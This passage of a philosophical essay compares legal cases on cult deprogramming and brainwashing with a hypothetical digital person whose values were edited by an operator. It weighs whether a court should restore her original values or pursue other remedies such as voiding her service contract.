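Unlike Eilers, edited Nora isn't pretending. But she too has never been free to leave, because she runs on the operator's computers. If the operator had already decided to keep her whatever she said, her agreement made no difference to what would happen to her.

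The costliest case for deprogrammers came in the 1990s. Three men handcuffed 18-year-old Jason Scott, taped his mouth and drove him to a rented beach house, where Rick Ross spent days trying to argue him out of a Christian fundamentalist group. According to Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay*, a criminal jury acquitted Ross, but a civil jury found that Scott's captors had violated his religious rights. The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999) puts the total award at nearly $5 million. More than $1 million of that was against the Cult Awareness Network, whose volunteers had put Scott's mother in touch with Ross. The network went bankrupt and disbanded.

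### Whether anyone had brainwashed them

The families' case depended on a psychological theory that experts disputed. Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein had studied what they called thought reform and coercive persuasion, and other writers applied these ideas to religious groups. Critics answered that brainwashing was a myth, or that it worked only alongside physical abuse or confinement. A psychiatrist who testified for the members in the California case called the theory speculative unless drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear was involved.

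Judges considered the theory again when former members began to sue the Church. David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, met two recruiters at a San Francisco bus stop in 1979. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night he went with them to a farm, where exercise, lectures and discussions filled every day. By his account, he learned on his twelfth day that he was among members of the Unification Church. He was angry but stayed, gave the Church $6,000 and joined. Months later, deprogrammers hired by his parents abducted him, and after three days he left the Church.

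In the Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Unification Church argued that it had cured any deception by telling Molko the truth before he joined. He replied that by then its methods had made him unable to refuse. The court held that Molko could sue for fraud. It didn't decide whether brainwashing existed, but held that the experts' disagreement left a question of fact for a trial. It also let the Church continue its own lawsuit against a man it accused of kidnapping and deprogramming Molko.

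Molko's argument applies directly to Nora, whose operator could wait until it was too late to tell her everything. The court also contrasted people whom a group deceives into such a process with a novice who knowingly enters a monastery. An original who asks to be edited is more like the novice.

The best-known evidence against the brainwashing theory comes from the sociologist Eileen Barker's 1984 book, *The Making of a Moonie*. ("Moonie" was a common name for the Church's members, but her later article *The Unification Church* explains that they now find it derogatory.) Barker followed 1,000 people whom the Church had persuaded to attend an overnight programme in 1979. About 900 had no further involvement. Around 80 joined for more than a week, and fewer than 40 were still members in 1981.

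Critics of the Church thought nearly 4 per cent was a remarkable result for one overnight programme, because only about 1 per cent of people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward, and those who did went home to their jobs afterwards. The Church may have been unusually persuasive, but since nine people in ten walked away, its method didn't overpower the will.

It could still take unfair advantage of the tenth. In its guide for recruiters, The Way told them to look for "individuals whose resistance is temporarily lowered because of loneliness" or exam worries. Some of the Unification Church's recruits also had good reason to complain of deception. According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), 18 per cent of American members admitted they hadn't realised whose church it was until after they joined.

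Deprogramming may have shaped former members' accounts, which makes them hard to use as evidence. In a survey of 426 former members of various groups by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins, 70 per cent had been deprogrammed. In Michael Langone's survey of 301, only 13 per cent had been, and 60 per cent had left without anyone intervening. Both surveys covered only people who had left, so they don't measure how often members leave by themselves.

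### Why an edit is different

A technique that worked on eight people in a hundred would be of little use to Nora's operator. Her edit works, and we assume it doesn't fade. This makes the case for intervening stronger than it was for the converts. Their parents could have waited and kept in touch, with a fair chance that their children would come home, but Nora might never change back on her own, however long her friends waited.

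Restoring Nora's old values from the snapshot would also be more drastic than deprogramming. Deprogrammers broke the law by holding people, but they tried to change people's beliefs mostly by arguing with them, and the arguments could fail. Peterson returned to her group, and Eilers never really left his. Restoring Nora's values would bypass her thinking altogether, and she would have no way to resist. Forcing her old values on her would be worse than deprogramming for much the same reasons that the edit was worse than a cult's recruiting. So the severity of the edit doesn't justify doing to Nora what the courts wouldn't let families do to converts.

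The court has much better evidence than the parents had, because it has the snapshot. Underwood's father remembered an open, curious daughter and now saw one who seemed childlike and artificially cheerful, but many parents might say that of a child who had taken up a religion they disliked. Still, the snapshot can't show that anyone has the right to restore Nora's old values.

### The restoration dilemma

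The court has a copy of the love of independence that the operator took from Nora, but restoring it would involve more than returning stolen property. The court would have to pause a competent woman who had said no, rewrite what she cared about without her agreement, and restart her as someone who would approve. The operator did the same thing to her when it took that love away. The court would have better motives than the operator, but Eilers's captors may have had good motives too.

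Edited Nora's mind is more like a badly healed injury than stolen property. A surgeon might be able to straighten the legs of the clown in Howard's story, whose father broke them to make him walk comically, but only by breaking them again. The surgeon would need the clown's permission, even though the father never asked for it. Edited Nora's mind is the result of a crime, but it is still hers, and her objection to a second edit counts. If she is a different person from the original, restoration would be even harder to defend, because it would end the life of someone who had done nothing wrong.

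Yet if the court leaves her as she is, the operator seems to get away with the edit, because he has the willing servant he wanted. Other operators would learn that a court may criticise an edit but will never reverse it, so they would only have to finish theirs before anyone found out.

Enoch distinguishes between interfering with a choice and helping someone carry it out. We often have reason to help a friend with a slightly foolish project because it is his life. If the people who wronged him gave him the wish, we have less reason to help, or none. Since the edit is the kind of injustice that in Enoch's view makes a preference nonautonomous, the court has little reason to help edited Nora serve an owner. It can decline to enforce the contract, but it needs a separate justification to rewrite her.

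Enoch argues that a preference's lack of autonomy removes one objection to interfering with it, but that others remain. Interventions tend to be expensive and only partly successful, and outsiders can seldom be sure how far injustice shaped a preference. They can easily mistake a woman who is sensibly making the best of bad options for one whose wishes are the product of oppression. Enoch therefore thinks it may be wise to protect people's choices more widely than autonomy requires.

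These are good reasons to leave converts alone, but they are weaker in edited Nora's case. The snapshot would make it fairly clear what had shaped her wish, and restoring her would probably work. A defender of her refusal needs an argument that doesn't depend on the court being ignorant or clumsy.

Sovereignty is the obvious candidate. Enoch discusses a Mormon woman who agrees to become a third wife. He says that even if injustice shaped her consent, refusing to take her choice seriously does seem to violate her sovereignty. The same is true of edited Nora, who ought to have the last word on whether anyone alters her mind. Enoch leaves open how much weight sovereignty has on its own, and suggests that it may then be somewhat easier to outweigh. Perhaps a court could override Nora's refusal if the edit had made her dangerous, but it has only made her content, which harms nobody else.

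Forced restoration wouldn't even recover everything she lost. Her life would fit her old values again, but only because a judge had overruled her, and that would not undo the first time she was overruled.

The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because the court can take away everything the operator gained without changing anything edited Nora cares about. He gained her work, the money it brings in and a legal claim to keep her.

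### What the court can do instead

The first step should be to end the owner's claim by declaring the contract void, making him pay for the work she has already done, moving her to a computer that neither he nor the operator controls, and forbidding anyone to edit her without her agreement. As the Eilers case suggests, we can learn very little from her decision to stay or go until she is actually able to leave.

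If she goes back to the same owner for ordinary wages, he will still profit somewhat from the edit. The court could prevent this by forbidding him to employ her. The ban would deny her one of her wishes, but she could look for similar work elsewhere, and it would deter other owners from buying edited servants.

The court could also show her the record. Deprogrammers relied heavily on information, and one former member testified in the California case that he left the Unification Church after he came to see some of its practices as deceptive. Information works on people who would mind if they knew, but edited Nora already knows about the edit and doesn't mind, so the record probably won't change her view. It may still contain things she hasn't heard, such as the original's reasons in her own words, or the operator's plans for what to do if she ever asked to leave. She should be free not to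 read it, since holding her in a room until she listened would repeat the methods of 1976.

Time away from her owner would probably help Nora less than it would help a convert, because she would still have the edit. A religious group keeps up its influence through constant company and a full timetable, and a convert who goes home for a month escapes both.

But time could help in another way. Just after the edit, her wish to serve couldn't become her own by Enoch's standard, because nearly all her motives for endorsing it came from the edit. After three years in the world, she would have friends, disappointments and opinions that the operator hadn't planned, and she could judge the wish partly by those. The values he gave her would have partly shaped these too, so the wish might never become entirely her own. But Enoch mentions that endorsing such a preference may help make someone's life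 as a whole more autonomous, even if the preference itself never becomes fully autonomous. If she then chose to keep house for a family and could leave whenever she liked, it would be hard to say the operator was still running her life.

The court can give her this time by ordering the owner to stay away from her for a year or two and leaving her to decide where to spend it. It shouldn't repeat the families' mistake by confining her.

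The court could run the snapshot as a separate person, a remedy that the families of cult members never had. Parents could get their old daughter back only if the convert disappeared. With the snapshot running, the original can have her life and friends again while edited Nora keeps her own mind, which removes much of the case for forced restoration. The two women would have to agree about the name, the savings and the friends, and the operator should pay for the second life, since he made it necessary. The original could also try to persuade edited Nora to change her mind. She would probably be more persuasive than any other deprogrammer, and edited Nora would still be free to leave.

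It repairs the wrong of suspending the original, but it isn't a complete remedy, because edited Nora still has the values that somebody chose for her. If that is a misfortune for her, she can get rid of it only by changing, and the only acceptable way to restore her old values directly is at her request.

She may never ask for the edit to be undone. If she does, the court can trust her request more easily than a refusal, because the edit pushed her toward refusing. But her refusal also counts, since a refusal can be effective even when its motive is poor, as with the man who turns down a job out of snobbery. So the court should undo the edit if she agrees after careful thought and leave it in place if she refuses, even though it knows the edit probably caused her refusal.

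A request would still need some care, because the snapshot contains the original's values but nothing edited Nora has come to care about since. She might lose her interest in people she met in service. She could ask for a partial restoration that brought back her concern for independence and left her friendships alone, if an editor could be that precise. A week's trial would help little, because by the end she would have her old love of independence back and would be very unlikely to give it up.
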